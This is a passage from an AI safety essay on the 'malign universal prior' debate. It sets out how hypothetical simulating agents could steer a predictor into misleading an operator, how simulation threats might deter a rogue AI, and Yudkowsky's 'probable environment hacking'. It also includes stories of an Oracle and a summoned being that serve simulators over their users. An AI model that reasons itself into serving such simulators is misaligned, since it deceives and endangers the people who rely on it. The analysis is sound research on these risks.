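If agents save bits by considering only sequences that matter, an honest program might do the same. It could contain a rule such as "print a sequence that someone feeds into a predictor before an important decision", without any universe of agents to apply the rule. Such a program would have the same S as the rival but would contain no agents with a motive to betray anyone.

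Christiano considered this possibility and thought such a program would be too long. To apply the rule, it would have to contain a definition of the universal prior and recognise when people use that prior for something important. He expected this definition to take far more bits than a simple universe, whose inhabitants could work out the rest. He argued that even a simple program for interpreting a language is much longer than the simplest universes one can write in that language.

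A universe of agents may also take more bits to specify than it seems to. Its physics must allow advanced computers, and its inhabitants must discover the idea of a universal prior and want to influence it. If only a small fraction of simple universes meet these conditions, picking out one that does takes extra bits. The honest program outweighs the malign one if its rule is shorter than the description of such a universe.

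### Why betrayal adds no description length

One objection is that a program that copies Ana for a million answers and then deceives the operator must be longer than one that only copies her. This is true if the programmer writes the deception into the program. The added instruction must state the new behaviour and the answer after which it begins, and choosing one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits.

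Xu replies that a malign hypothesis contains no such instruction. It contains laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. Agents evolve, work out their situation and decide for their own reasons to predict accurately until deception becomes worthwhile. Their plan follows from the program, much as the moves in a game between two copies of a chess program follow from its code. The programmer doesn't need to write those moves into the code, so a surprising move late in the game doesn't make the program longer.

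Even with this reply, deception still reduces a hypothesis's prior weight somewhat. Christiano suspected that some agents would "play it straight" and predict accurately forever, although he thought most would eventually act on their own aims. If only one universe in eight contained agents who betray their users, the malign hypotheses would have an eighth of the agents' combined weight, which is equivalent to three extra bits. In the 1,600-bit example, that would cancel the shorter rival's advantage.

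*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that a complete hypothesis about being in a simulation must also specify when the agents intervene. Suppose a thousand simulations of Ana have equal weight and the agents intervene at a different decision in each. Then only a thousandth of the simulations' combined weight affects any particular decision, a loss of about ten bits. Each decision that passes without interference also rules out the simulation in which the agents would have intervened there.

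According to the essay, the predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind, because decisions important enough to pick out with a short description become rare over time. But it could learn this very slowly, and the possibility of interference might affect its predictions for many years, especially around important decisions.

### Choosing the version of the prior at random

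The agents benefit from knowing which version of the universal prior people use, so people could try to make their choice unpredictable. Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine the universal Turing machine. Agents in another universe would then have to simulate our history in great detail to learn which machine to target.

Suppose that such targeting shortened the rival by 20 bits and brought its length down to 1,597. Without the targeting, the rival would take 1,617 bits, and the odds would change from 8 to 1 in its favour to about 131,000 to 1 against.

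Xu identifies two assumptions that the method depends on. The first is that simulating our history precisely is difficult, which may not be true for agents with far more computing power than we have. The second is that agents in different universes cannot cooperate. If they could, a group whose members each specialised in a different language could target whichever version people chose.

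## Checking whether simulated agents could gain control of the predictions

Christiano's argument requires a simple universe with agents who can work out which part of their world a predictor would read, and who want to use it. In 2021 Michael Cohen, a co-author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argued that the agents could never identify that part and would risk their own existence by tampering with it. Christiano replied at length, and the two eventually agreed on which probabilities to compare, but not on which was larger.

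### Could the agents tell what their program prints?

Cohen describes the universal prior using a Turing machine with an input tape that supplies random bits, several work tapes for calculations, and an output tape. The machine's instructions determine what it writes on each tape, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. The agents' whole world exists on the work tapes, but the predictor compares only the output tape with Ana's record.

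The machine can write on the output tape but never reads it, so nothing on that tape can affect the work tapes. Even if the machine copied one work tape onto the output tape, the inhabitants would notice no difference. They could discover all their laws of physics and still have observed nothing about how the output works.

The simulated agents also couldn't tell whether a change in their world would print a 0 or a 1. Cohen gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, so for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine computes the same world and writes a 0. Agents who wanted the operator to read "approve" would therefore not know which of two opposite actions to take.

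Christiano had expected agents to concentrate on simple locations, such as the cell where their universe began. Cohen objects that the output instructions are independent of the instructions that run the world, so a location that looks special to the inhabitants has no special connection to the output. He thinks a simple location is an unlikely source. The agents matter only if their machine has a large posterior weight, in which case it is probably one of the simplest machines that print the observed string. If the string came from a simple location, a much simpler machine could have printed it without computing a civilisation. The agents should therefore expect the output to reflect the most complicated features of their world, which are hard to change. The best plan Cohen could think of was to live in a way that supports what he would want observers to believe about how the world works,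 for instance by trying to show that virtue is rewarded, but he thought even this was unlikely to work.

The agents' one piece of evidence is that they exist. Suppose they believe that somebody runs their world to predict a stream of data and will stop when a prediction fails. They can then infer that the output has matched the data so far, so the safest policy is to carry on as before. A deliberate error would end their world, so Cohen calls betrayal suicidal. He expects far more of them to support keeping the simulation running than ending it for one chance to mislead strangers.

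The last difficulty Cohen raises is timing. Copying another record makes sense only if the machine has not printed anything yet. Most simple machines that produce life would start printing long before life appeared, and a machine that waited would need extra instructions to detect when to start.

### Christiano's story of a civilisation that tries

Christiano answered with a story, which he said was not especially realistic. A civilisation spreads through its universe and discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states could produce its physics. It has simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. Its members see nothing natural or meaningful about Turing machines, so they take the simplicity of their physics as a clue that they may exist only in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal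 prior.

The simulated agents devote a tiny fraction of their resources to this possibility, which still amounts to a billion billion years of work. They look for output rules that start extremely late, or only under conditions that never occur naturally, and ignore the many rules that would have started printing long ago. They then write their chosen sequence into many possible channels at once, by running unprecedented high-energy experiments and building enormous structures and vast numbers of cameras, but they never learn whether any of it worked.

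Each of the simulated agents' guesses about the output is probably wrong. Christiano answers that the honest hypothesis is also improbable, because a random program that computes our universe almost certainly does not print what a particular camera sees. He illustrated this with arbitrary numbers. If one output rule in 2^1000 reads the camera and one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, agents who control those events have an advantage of 2^400 over the honest hypothesis, although their own chance of success is tiny.

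He also gave a reason to expect such an advantage. Suppose the physics is Conway's Game of Life and a computer inside it stores Ana's answers as magnetised spots on a moving disk. A program would need many extra instructions to find the disk and interpret the spots. Agents who understood the physics could instead put the same answers into a single cell, one per time step, or repeat them in a huge number of places.

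The symmetry between 0 and 1 matters very little. Suppose the agents encode Ana's whole record followed by "approve", but the machine reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. It then prints the opposite of every answer in the record, so the predictor discards it. The machine can't print the record correctly and reverse only the final answer. The agents lose one bit by having to guess the code, but an honest program also has to specify which voltage in Ana's computer means yes.

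Cohen restated his objection in terms of information. A machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the agents cannot reduce by reasoning. Christiano accepted the mathematics but thought it irrelevant, because the agents only need to know which output rules are likely and which of those they can control. They could choose among these at random, so looking for the best strategy should work at least as well, and Christiano expected it to work many orders of magnitude better.

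Cohen later conceded that writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in the world a program computes makes that string slightly more likely to appear in the output, because programs tend to print things that are simple to describe given that world. He still thought the agents' control would be extremely weak and imprecise. But Ana's record is also a particular string, so even weak control could matter if the honest hypothesis is improbable enough.

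### Would the agents want to do it?

Christiano answers the charge of suicide by arguing that nobody is running the agents' program. No computer could run every program in the universal prior, so he imagined a predictor that reasons about the prior and estimates its predictions. Many programs also compute the same world and differ only in what they print, so the agents do not belong to a single machine. They want some of those programs to print a useful sequence, and their world does not stop when one of the programs makes a wrong prediction.

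This weakens Cohen's objection but creates another difficulty. Agents in a world that nobody runs can affect a decision only if somebody elsewhere reasons correctly about what they would do. Some agents might not regard this as a reason to act. Christiano granted that his argument is weaker if few agents do, and fails if none do. He described this as his main uncertainty.

The two also disagreed about whether a civilisation could save resources by attempting influence with a probability of only 1%, as Christiano suggested. This would reduce the weight of its hypothesis by about seven bits. Cohen replied that it would reduce the expected benefit as much as the resources used, like paying one dollar for a 1% chance of a hundred-dollar pair of shoes. But influence is not proportional to weight. If the agents' hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, they control 99.9% of the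 prediction, and if the agents make the attempt only half the time, they still control 99.8%. Christiano's argument works when the agents start far ahead, but if they are only a few bits ahead, losing seven bits would put them behind.

### The two probabilities

Ana's record is one of many that people might use for important decisions. Agents who copy such records must choose hers among them, but so must an honest program that picks an important record directly. The cost of this choice appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is a comparison of two probabilities:

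- the probability that a random program reads a channel where agents have written an important record;
- the probability that a random program selects an important record by a direct rule, with no agents involved.

Christiano concluded that if the agents' probability is higher than the direct rule's, the agents control every important prediction. If the direct rule's probability is higher, the agents might take over a few of these predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless the two probabilities are very close.

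Cohen estimated how many bits each would take. The ranges show how far his estimates might move if he thought about them for another hour.

| What the program must specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output has not started yet | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important records | 15 bits | 8–35 |
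| They decide to betray the user | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 bits | |
| Direct rule, without agents | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The direct rule is 66 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 against the agents. The ranges also allow the opposite result, because the agents need only 47 bits with the lowest figure in every row, and the direct rule could take 100. However, Cohen expected the errors in his estimates to go in the same direction, which makes this reversal less likely than the ranges suggest.

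Christiano replied that if the direct rule may search through many universes for an important record, the agents' hypothesis should be allowed to search too. A program could look for a "beacon", his term for a pattern that agents had built to attract attention. This search would replace the first three rows of the table and possibly most of the fourth. He thought a beacon would be far easier to describe than an important prediction. He also found Cohen's last two figures surprisingly pessimistic, since together they imply that only one civilisation in a million would attempt the deception. Cohen based his figure for betrayal on his argument about survival, assuming that 31 out of 32 civilisations trying to influence their output would do so to stay in existence.

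Cohen agreed that searching for beacons would save a good deal. But the program would also have to interpret the physical pattern as bits and choose between beacons that disagreed. He tentatively thought the two searches differ in length by at most 8 to 15 bits.

The exchange stops at about this point. If the beacon search is 8 to 15 bits shorter, the outcome depends on how many bits the agents' motives add. With all 20 of Cohen's bits for motives, the direct rule is shorter by 5 to 12 bits, but with only his five bits for betrayal, the agents' program is shorter by 3 to 10. Christiano expected the agents to win easily. Neither wrote out either program, so these figures are their intuitions about program length.

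### Five further objections

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies to five objections, some of which overlap with Cohen's.

**Inaccessible channels.** Agents may be unable to reach the simplest channels. Most of our universe is too far away for humans ever to affect, and in the Game of Life the simplest rule reads a cell from the first time step, long before any agents exist. Xu answers that honest programs can't use the simplest rules either, since a program that predicts Ana must start reading when her record starts. A late start can also have a short description. An arbitrary time step around 10^100 would take about 332 bits to state, but the number 10^100 itself takes only a few symbols, and agents can arrange to begin at a round number. This reply convincingly answers the objection about time, but the objection about distance is harder to dismiss. Agents need at least one location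 that is both simple to describe and within reach, and whether they have one depends on their physics.

A rule might read a cell at every time step, faster than any agent could calculate what to put there. Xu suggests that agents could work out the whole sequence in advance and broadcast it later. That would solve the problem of slow calculation, but it may be physically impossible for any machine to change the cell that quickly. The agents would then have to use a slower channel, which might take more bits to describe. An honest program also needs bits to specify how often to read Ana's answers, so the slower channel may add few bits by comparison.

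**Computing power.** Simulating other universes takes resources that the agents could use for things they value. Xu considers this an open empirical question, but notes that the amount of computing power needed is fairly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some civilisations would have far more computing power than others. The amount needed may be less fixed than that, because the agents would need a detailed simulation of Ana's surroundings, and another for every record they wanted to copy. A reply in the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts that a malign hypothesis must also run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor. Of the five objections, this one gives the strongest reason to doubt that the agents would have a motive to act.

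Xu observes that agents would also have no incentive to influence the universal prior if civilisations everywhere recognised the danger and avoided using the prior for decisions. Agents would then target only users who had not noticed the danger, or who had enough computing power to start relying on the prior as soon as they discovered it.

Xu's earlier reply, that the agents choose betrayal themselves, answers the objection that betrayal makes a program longer. But many agents might choose not to betray, and Cohen allows five bits for this.

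Agents with different aims might push predictions in opposite directions, realise that their efforts cancel, and give up. Xu replies that a single universe a few bits simpler than its competitors may dominate any given version of the prior. Different agents may also care about different decisions. Even if 100 equally influential agents, each from a different universe, wanted to change the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1%. Exactly one would then act about 37% of the time, none would act another 37%, and two or more would act and conflict the remaining 26%.

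Even if cancellation occurred, it would not make the predictor safe. Suppose malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by 8 to 1, and half their weight favours approving a change that Ana would refuse. With the error rates used earlier, the predictor would give approval a probability of about 45%, when the true figure is 1%. An operator who follows the likelier answer would still refuse the change, but one who draws answers at random from the predictor's probabilities would approve it almost half the time.

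### Steiner's argument that the prior is malign but harmless in practice

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, first had the intuition that there are too few simple universes to manipulate all the complicated ones. He changed his mind after estimating the description lengths, and was about 85% confident in the result.

Steiner compares two kinds of program that could explain everything a person has ever observed. He puts a lifetime of sensory signals at about 10^16 bits. Writing down the state of the Earth directly would take around 10^51 bits, so a short honest program has to compute the whole universe and then find the observer in it. Describing the universe might take only a few hundred bits. Describing the observer's design might take a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or about 10^8 for a human, counting functional DNA. The program must also pick out this observer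 from all others of the same design. Steiner expects this to take many bits because quantum events create many versions of each observer. Listening to a Geiger counter for a few years would be enough to produce 10^8 random bits that distinguish one version from another.

The manipulating program has to specify the agents' universe, a simple location in it, and the record they copy. To choose the record, the agents first pick out our universe and then someone in it who uses the universal prior. If only one person ever uses it, this last step takes almost no bits, whereas the honest program may need 10^8 bits or more to pick out the same person. The agents' program would then get far more weight than the honest one. If every similar observer uses the prior, the agents need the same long code as the honest program and must also specify their own universe, so the prediction is probably safe.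 Someone who is the first to use the prior, and uses it for a decision with large consequences, is easy to single out, so their prediction is at risk again. The prior can't be computed, but Steiner thinks agents could get around this by simulating each world up to the moment when somebody consults it.

The quantum versions may favour the agents less than this suggests. If Ana's operator consults the prior in one version of events, other operators do so in a vast number of versions, with slightly different records. The agents must specify which record they mean, so the number of bits they save depends on the share of observers who use the prior. If one in a trillion does, the agents save about 40 bits, which would not offset a few hundred bits for specifying a second universe. Steiner's conclusion, like Christiano's, would then depend on how rare users of the prior are.

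Despite his conclusion, Steiner sees no practical danger for AI. Nobody has a machine that computes the universal prior, and he expects practical approximations to ignore universes they cannot simulate. He also doubts that a predictor could use abstract reasoning alone to work out what the agents want.

One commenter asked why that should be so hard, since a predictor that expects simple things could guess what simple universes contain. Steiner answered that inhabitants of a simple universe need not have simple desires, since humans live in one too, and that the long-term effect of a string of bits is usually unclear. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bomb built to destroy the universe whenever the output was a 1, in which case it would be reasonable to guess that most agents would avoid printing a 1.

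Another commenter doubted that a universe with almost unlimited computing power could have a short description. Steiner pointed to a short program that runs every other program by advancing each of them a few steps at a time. The commenter agreed that such a program is simple but said it is extremely slow, and that the agents must finish all their calculations before the output rule reaches the place where they write. Steiner's example therefore shows that a short program can contain any amount of computation, but it doesn't show that agents could use that computation in time.

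The reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* who traced the problem to bridge rules rejects Steiner's reassurance, arguing that a powerful predictor might estimate what other civilisations typically want without simulating them in detail. Relying on the predictor's inability to do this would become less safe as predictors improved. Another participant in that discussion thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, and that the real mistake was building a predictor much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* also raises many doubts about whether such an attack would work.

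The premises in dispute, and the evidence that could bear on them, are as follows.

| Premise | Who disputes it, and why | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Very short programs contain agents with enough computing power | A commenter on Steiner's argument, who thinks the agents could not finish their calculations in time | Short programs whose worlds support evolution and fast computation |
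| Agents can find and control a channel | Cohen, because they cannot observe the output | A count, for small programs, of output rules that read engineered patterns and rules that read ordinary objects |
| Agents want to influence the prior | Cohen, because they might end their own world; Christiano is also unsure | A theory of when agents have reason to influence someone who only reasons about them |
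| Agents can afford to copy a record accurately | The computing-cost objection | The cost of simulating one person's surroundings closely enough to match her answers |
| Agents reach important records more cheaply than a direct rule does | Cohen, who estimates the direct rule at 66 bits shorter | Both programs written out in several simple languages |
| Agents' influences do not cancel | The objection that their aims differ | How far the simplest universe outweighs its competitors |
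| The danger extends to predictors that people can build | Steiner, because practical systems cannot simulate such universes | Whether a predictor with limited computing power ever represents such agents |

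## Deciding whether a belief in simulation is an error

Cohen, Christiano and Steiner disagreed about how much weight simulating agents could gain. If they gain most of it, the predictor treats its inputs as the product of a simulation whose operators may interfere. Better reasoning could remove this belief if it is a mistake. But if the belief follows from good reasoning, a more capable predictor would hold it more firmly, and Ana's operator would need protection from a predictor that works as designed.

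### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

The idea of steering an AI by simulating it began as a safety proposal. Rolf Nelson posted it on the SL4 mailing list in 2007 and developed it in a series of blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He asked how people with no power over a hostile AI could persuade it to let them live. They might convince it that it could be in a simulation controlled by a friend of theirs, who would reward it for treating them well and punish it for harming them.

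Nelson's worked example uses a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which predicts with the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI, and a coin toss decides which of them does. Alice would succeed, but Bob would build AIXI by mistake, and nobody can tell this in advance. Before the toss, Alice promises that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate Bob's AI and give it the inputs it would have received if Bob had won. Bob's AI therefore receives the same inputs whoever wins.

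Bob's AI can eliminate everyone, which earns a reward of 1 if Bob really won and 0 in the simulation, where Alice's AI would shut it off. Or it can take control but leave people free, which earns 0.999 in both cases. If p is the probability that it is in the simulation, eliminating everyone has an expected reward of 1 − p. Leaving people free is better whenever p is above 0.001, so deterrence works even if the simulation hypothesis is almost ten bits longer than its rival. The two hypotheses differ mainly in how they locate the AI's inputs. One might locate them at the first powerful AI ever to exist, and the other at the second.

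Nelson thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working. It might fail because the AI destroyed the world before considering that it could be in a simulation, or because its programmers had given it an axiom that its world is real. He called an AI with such an axiom irrational, in the sense that AIs in its position would achieve their goals better on average if they took the possibility of simulation seriously. He admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept the argument themselves. The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a human version in 2004 and concluded that a rational villain, Dr Evil, should let himself be deterred, but Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga would not give in if he really faced the choice.

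A later version by David Matolcsi, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces the punishment with a reward. If humanity succeeds in building a safe superintelligence, its descendants would simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. Any simulated AI that took over but spared the humans would receive ten real planets. For an AI that wants as many planets as possible, sparing the humans loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated, so it should spare them if the probability of simulation is above 1 in 11. Here the simulations would exist and the simulators would give the reward, so an AI that expected both would not be making a mistake.

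### How simulated copies could redirect a goal

Hostile agents could use the same method against an AI that people want to keep safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this "probable environment hacking" in the Arbital entry *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of an AI, and the original cannot tell whether it is one of them. The most likely cause of its inputs is then a simulation, and the superintelligence can choose what that simulation contains. This matters if the AI's goal, such as "do what the programmers at the keyboard really want", refers to the cause of its inputs.

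No signal passes between the two. The harm comes from the local AI's own model of the superintelligence, and Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its inputs and treats itself as part of the world that contains those causes.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its part of the universe and to use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory chooses as if its choice also settled what accurate models of it predict.
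3. Beliefs about the AI's surroundings can change what it tries to achieve.

In an online discussion of this problem, one participant imagined an alien superintelligence called Mu that attacks a value-learning system, which infers a person's goals by observing her. Mu runs simulations that replace the system's human with a "muman", a being that looks human but has Mu's values. If the system observes Ana but thinks it is probably in one of these simulations, it concludes that a muman is typing. Even if the muman's answers always match Ana's, the system will serve Mu, because it treats those answers as evidence of the muman's goals.

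A pure predictor is harder to exploit in this way. Because it infers no goals, the simulators gain nothing until their simulated human gives an answer that Ana would not. But the third condition doesn't protect Ana's operator, who acts on the forecast. A belief about the predictor's surroundings can change the forecast and therefore what happens on the grid.

Yudkowsky's main remedy, in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, is to design a limited AI that does not think about aliens at all. He knows of no task that would require such an AI to do so. However, a capable AI would naturally think about them, for example when trying to explain why humans have never observed another civilisation. Christiano objected that people can already imagine these scenarios, so trying to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them seems futile. He also expected any system with that much computing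 power to need a sound estimate of its own robustness anyway. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI whose preferences keep it from using its full abilities. If it modelled a hostile mind that had no such limits, the model could be more dangerous than the AI itself.

### The dispute over whether the belief is false

In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano classified it as a failure of learning if an AI is so sure it is in a simulation that it makes tens of thousands of errors. After predicting interference a hundred times and seeing none, he argued, the AI should learn the general principle that it is not in a simulation. He attributed the AI's confidence to a rule that it is equally likely to be any observer with the same experiences, so a million simulated copies give odds of a million to one that it is simulated. AIXI does not use this rule. It compares all programs that predict its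 inputs, and some fairly simple ones ignore the possibility of simulation. Christiano also thought that calling such beliefs "true" or "false" assumed too much philosophy.

Yudkowsky doubted that the belief was an error. A superintelligence would need very little computation to simulate an early AI. It would prefer to bluff and avoid even that computation, but if the AI can predict it well enough to detect a bluff, the superintelligence has a reason to run the simulations. The belief would then be correct, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave it in place.

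Both standards can apply to the same predictor. If a million copies exist and one of them serves Ana's operator, "I am in a simulation" is true for nearly all of them, but the operator receives predictions only from the copy for which it is false. Judged by its usefulness to her, that copy is wrong every time it predicts interference, as Christiano says. However, his remedy needs a long series of failed predictions, so it would not help if the simulators planned to interfere only once, at a decision that nobody could reverse.

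### Wei Dai's accounting

The universal prior does not simply count copies, so we need to restate the argument in terms of description length. We can do this by dividing each hypothesis into laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer, as Wei Dai proposed in reply to Cole Wyeth, who had rejected Christiano's argument. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* uses the name Predictoria for the universe where somebody relies on the universal prior, and Adversaria for the universe whose inhabitants want to influence the predictions.

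Both universes have the same laws, and Adversaria contains the trillion simulations mentioned earlier. Dai imagines them as physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. Their number makes it easier to pick one out. If a trillion of the 10^24 planets in Adversaria are suitable reconstructions, picking out any one of them takes about 40 bits, instead of the 80 needed for a particular planet.

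Dai grants that some civilisations will be unable or unwilling to do this, but expects the number of reconstructions to make up for it. If only one civilisation in a million did so, the loss would be 20 bits, and the simulations would still outweigh the real Predictoria by about a million to one.

By this accounting, Predictoria's inhabitants should constantly expect departures from their normal physics, so normal days would be evidence against simulation. Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favor of simulation, and each simulation has a 10% chance of interfering at any important decision. Each decision that passes without interference multiplies the odds by 0.9, so after 132 such decisions the inhabitants are more likely to be in the real Predictoria than in a simulation.

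Dai anticipated this objection. Once the simulators have interfered and observed the result for a while, they can stop that simulation and use the computers to run another up-to-date, untouched copy of the real Predictoria. This keeps the supply of untouched copies and the odds the same, but it cannot do so forever. The weights of all programs add up to at most one, and each interference uses up some of that weight because the altered copy no longer matches what Predictoria's inhabitants observe. Reusing the computers this way can therefore delay the predictor's recovery, possibly for a very long time, but cannot prevent it.

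### Wyeth's change of mind

After conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Wyeth moved away from his earlier view that the argument describes no attack. The universal prior weights programs that could generate a stream of data, but gives no extra weight to streams that reach a person or a computer. Yet anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. A reasoner that knew this would not be surprised to receive its data through a machine.

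The universal prior needs extra bits to encode this fact, which simulating agents might avoid using by ignoring places without decision makers. Wyeth therefore treats the omission as a real mistake that could allow an attack. He thinks a security-minded person would have expected some such vulnerability without knowing the details. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to prove that AIXI fails as a model of an agent that is part of its world. They focus on a variant that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations.

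Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to one for intelligent design. A person might think it unlikely that she would be a conscious being rather than a rock, infer that a conscious creator took an interest in her, and try to please the creator in case he overturns the laws of nature. Wyeth once believed that a preference for simplicity would defeat both arguments. He now thinks the universal prior would give this kind of reasoning more weight than people do, because it initially assigns a low probability to something people take for granted.

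He still doubts that an attack would succeed, because so many conditions have to hold together. Some of these, such as enough computing power and a motive to influence other universes, had already come up in the debate with Cohen. Wyeth adds others:

- Adversaria must evolve its intelligent life. A program with a definition of intelligence written into it could use that definition to find the predictor directly and would not need Adversaria.
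- Life must appear fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Xu's observation that a huge round number can have a short description weakens this condition.
- Rival simulators may have to coordinate. None of them can compute the universal prior, which may make it hard for them to reason about one another.
- Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it.
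- Somebody in Predictoria must be able to work out what Adversaria wants, at least approximately.

Even if all of these hold, Wyeth does not expect Adversaria to start far ahead, and it loses weight as time passes. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, but offers no calculation to support this, and he is unsure whether the question matters for building safe AI. One commenter expected any attempt to make the attack mathematically exact to fail at one of these obstacles or at one nobody had noticed yet.

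### Predictors that do not use the universal prior

The reviewer who traced the malign prior to bridge rules argued that the omission Wyeth identified is not peculiar to the universal prior, so engineers could not avoid the problem just by choosing another. The reviewer illustrated this with a story in which wizards summon a highly intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. She soon understands the world's laws but wonders why she is herself and not a milkmaid or a random clump of water. She studies which simple universes contain civilisations and what those civilisations want, and finds that many of them would simulate her point of view to influence her. Being simulated would explain her position better than anything else she knows, so she decides to serve the simulators.

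The story does not depend on Solomonoff's mathematics. The reviewer added that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. A milkmaid in the same world would find it less convincing, because nobody has much reason to target her. Ana and her predictor could also reason correctly from the same facts and disagree about whether they are in a simulation. Another participant could not imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument, and thought an AI might stop and ask for help when this reasoning conflicted with its ordinary goals. The reviewer replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, but one that tolerated some conflict would still act on the malign hypotheses, because they could look astronomically more likely than the true one.

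Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In his example, humanity must decide whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its unjust territorial demands. People ask an honest, superintelligent Oracle how likely their president is to approve of each choice, looking back ten years later. By any normal calculation, humans would win the war and the president would approve of having fought.

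The Oracle reasons that simulating only itself and its observations takes little compute, so a single real decision this important could have millions of simulated counterparts. Somebody might run these simulations to influence Oracles elsewhere. The Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common across the universes than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if it recommends surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. It tells the humans that surrender is more likely to win approval.

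Matolcsi's simulators dominate by running many simulations, whereas under the universal prior a single simulation in an easily described place could be enough. He regards the arguments as otherwise the same. His version also avoids the objection that nobody can compute the universal prior, because the simulators can live in a universe like ours and the Oracle only needs reasonable guesses about them. Before he changed his mind, Wyeth called this a correct generalisation but noted that neither version rested on reliable calculations.

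Several commenters thought the Oracle was defective because it performs well in simulations and terribly in the world where people use it. One listed three steps as implausible: the Oracle wrongly decides that it is in a simulation, it tries to please a simulated president, and it assumes that the simulators want surrender. Matolcsi rejected the first two descriptions, replying that most copies of the Oracle really are in simulations and that it is only reporting what it expects to observe.

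Matolcsi conceded that the guess about the simulators' values is speculative. A critic argued that living in a simulation provides almost no evidence about what its creators want, so no action should seem safer than its opposite. Matolcsi answered that all possible simulators would benefit if humanity handed power to an AI that worked out their various values and served them. This gives the Oracle a reason to favour at least one harmful action without knowing any particular simulator's wishes. However, he has low confidence in the more detailed steps and thinks probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

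### Refusing influence and weighing the stakes

An agent could accept that it may be in a simulation and still not do what the simulators want. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed a policy of refusal. Simulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect to gain influence over it. Before it adopts any policy, the agent might find that

P(real world | observations) < P(simulation run to influence me | observations).

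If the agent reliably ignores simulators, the simulators have no motive to run the simulation, and the probability on the right falls to zero. On this view, malign priors are dangerous mainly to agents with a poor decision theory.

Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose a policy. A malign hypothesis might just make the agent's model of the world predict that every action except one will end in disaster, without anything that looks like a threat from a simulator. To refuse that action, the agent would first have to suspect manipulation, and that suspicion would have to come from the same model. The proposal also relies on reasoning about what would follow if the agent's own policy were different, and its proponent admitted that the mathematics for this had not been worked out.

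Matolcsi prefers to weigh each hypothesis by what is at stake. He thinks the Oracle's users' biggest mistake was asking for a probability, because a decision usually has far larger consequences in the real world than in a simulation that uses little compute. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the operator of Ana's grid is in a simulation. A real blackout would affect ten million people, while the simulation contains only ten. The real case has a probability of about 0.001 but accounts for 1,000 times as much expected harm as the simulated one, so the operator should act as if the grid is real.

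Matolcsi applies the rule to his own life. He considered it likely that he was in a short simulation while writing about the subject, and thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before the simulation ended. But he would have refused to bet $100 on it, because the money would be worth nothing to him if he won. If simulators offer something valuable outside the simulation, as in his plan with the ten planets, he considers the offer a fair deal that should affect the agent's choice.

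Anyone who makes a large enough promise could exploit an agent that weighs stakes without limit. One commenter compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens an astronomical amount of suffering if refused. Even a tiny probability that the threat is real can dominate the calculation. Another commenter pointed out that the rule makes decisions less sensitive to the prior over possible worlds, but still requires a prior to calculate the stakes.

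### Why a predictor of a person cannot adopt these replies

Both replies are rules for choosing actions, but a pure predictor doesn't choose actions. It outputs its belief about Ana's next answer, so it could avoid being influenced only if it reported something other than what it believes.

Weighing the stakes runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the predictor assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of simulation, and that the simulated Ana would approve a dangerous change with a probability of 99% and the real Ana with a probability of 1%. The predictor then reports 98.9%. If it weighted each hypothesis by the number of people affected, it would report 1.1%, which is close to the real Ana's 1%. But its designers asked for its probability for its next input, which is still 98.9%. Training on the recorded answers could not teach the predictor to make this correction either, because both hypotheses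 fit those answers equally well.

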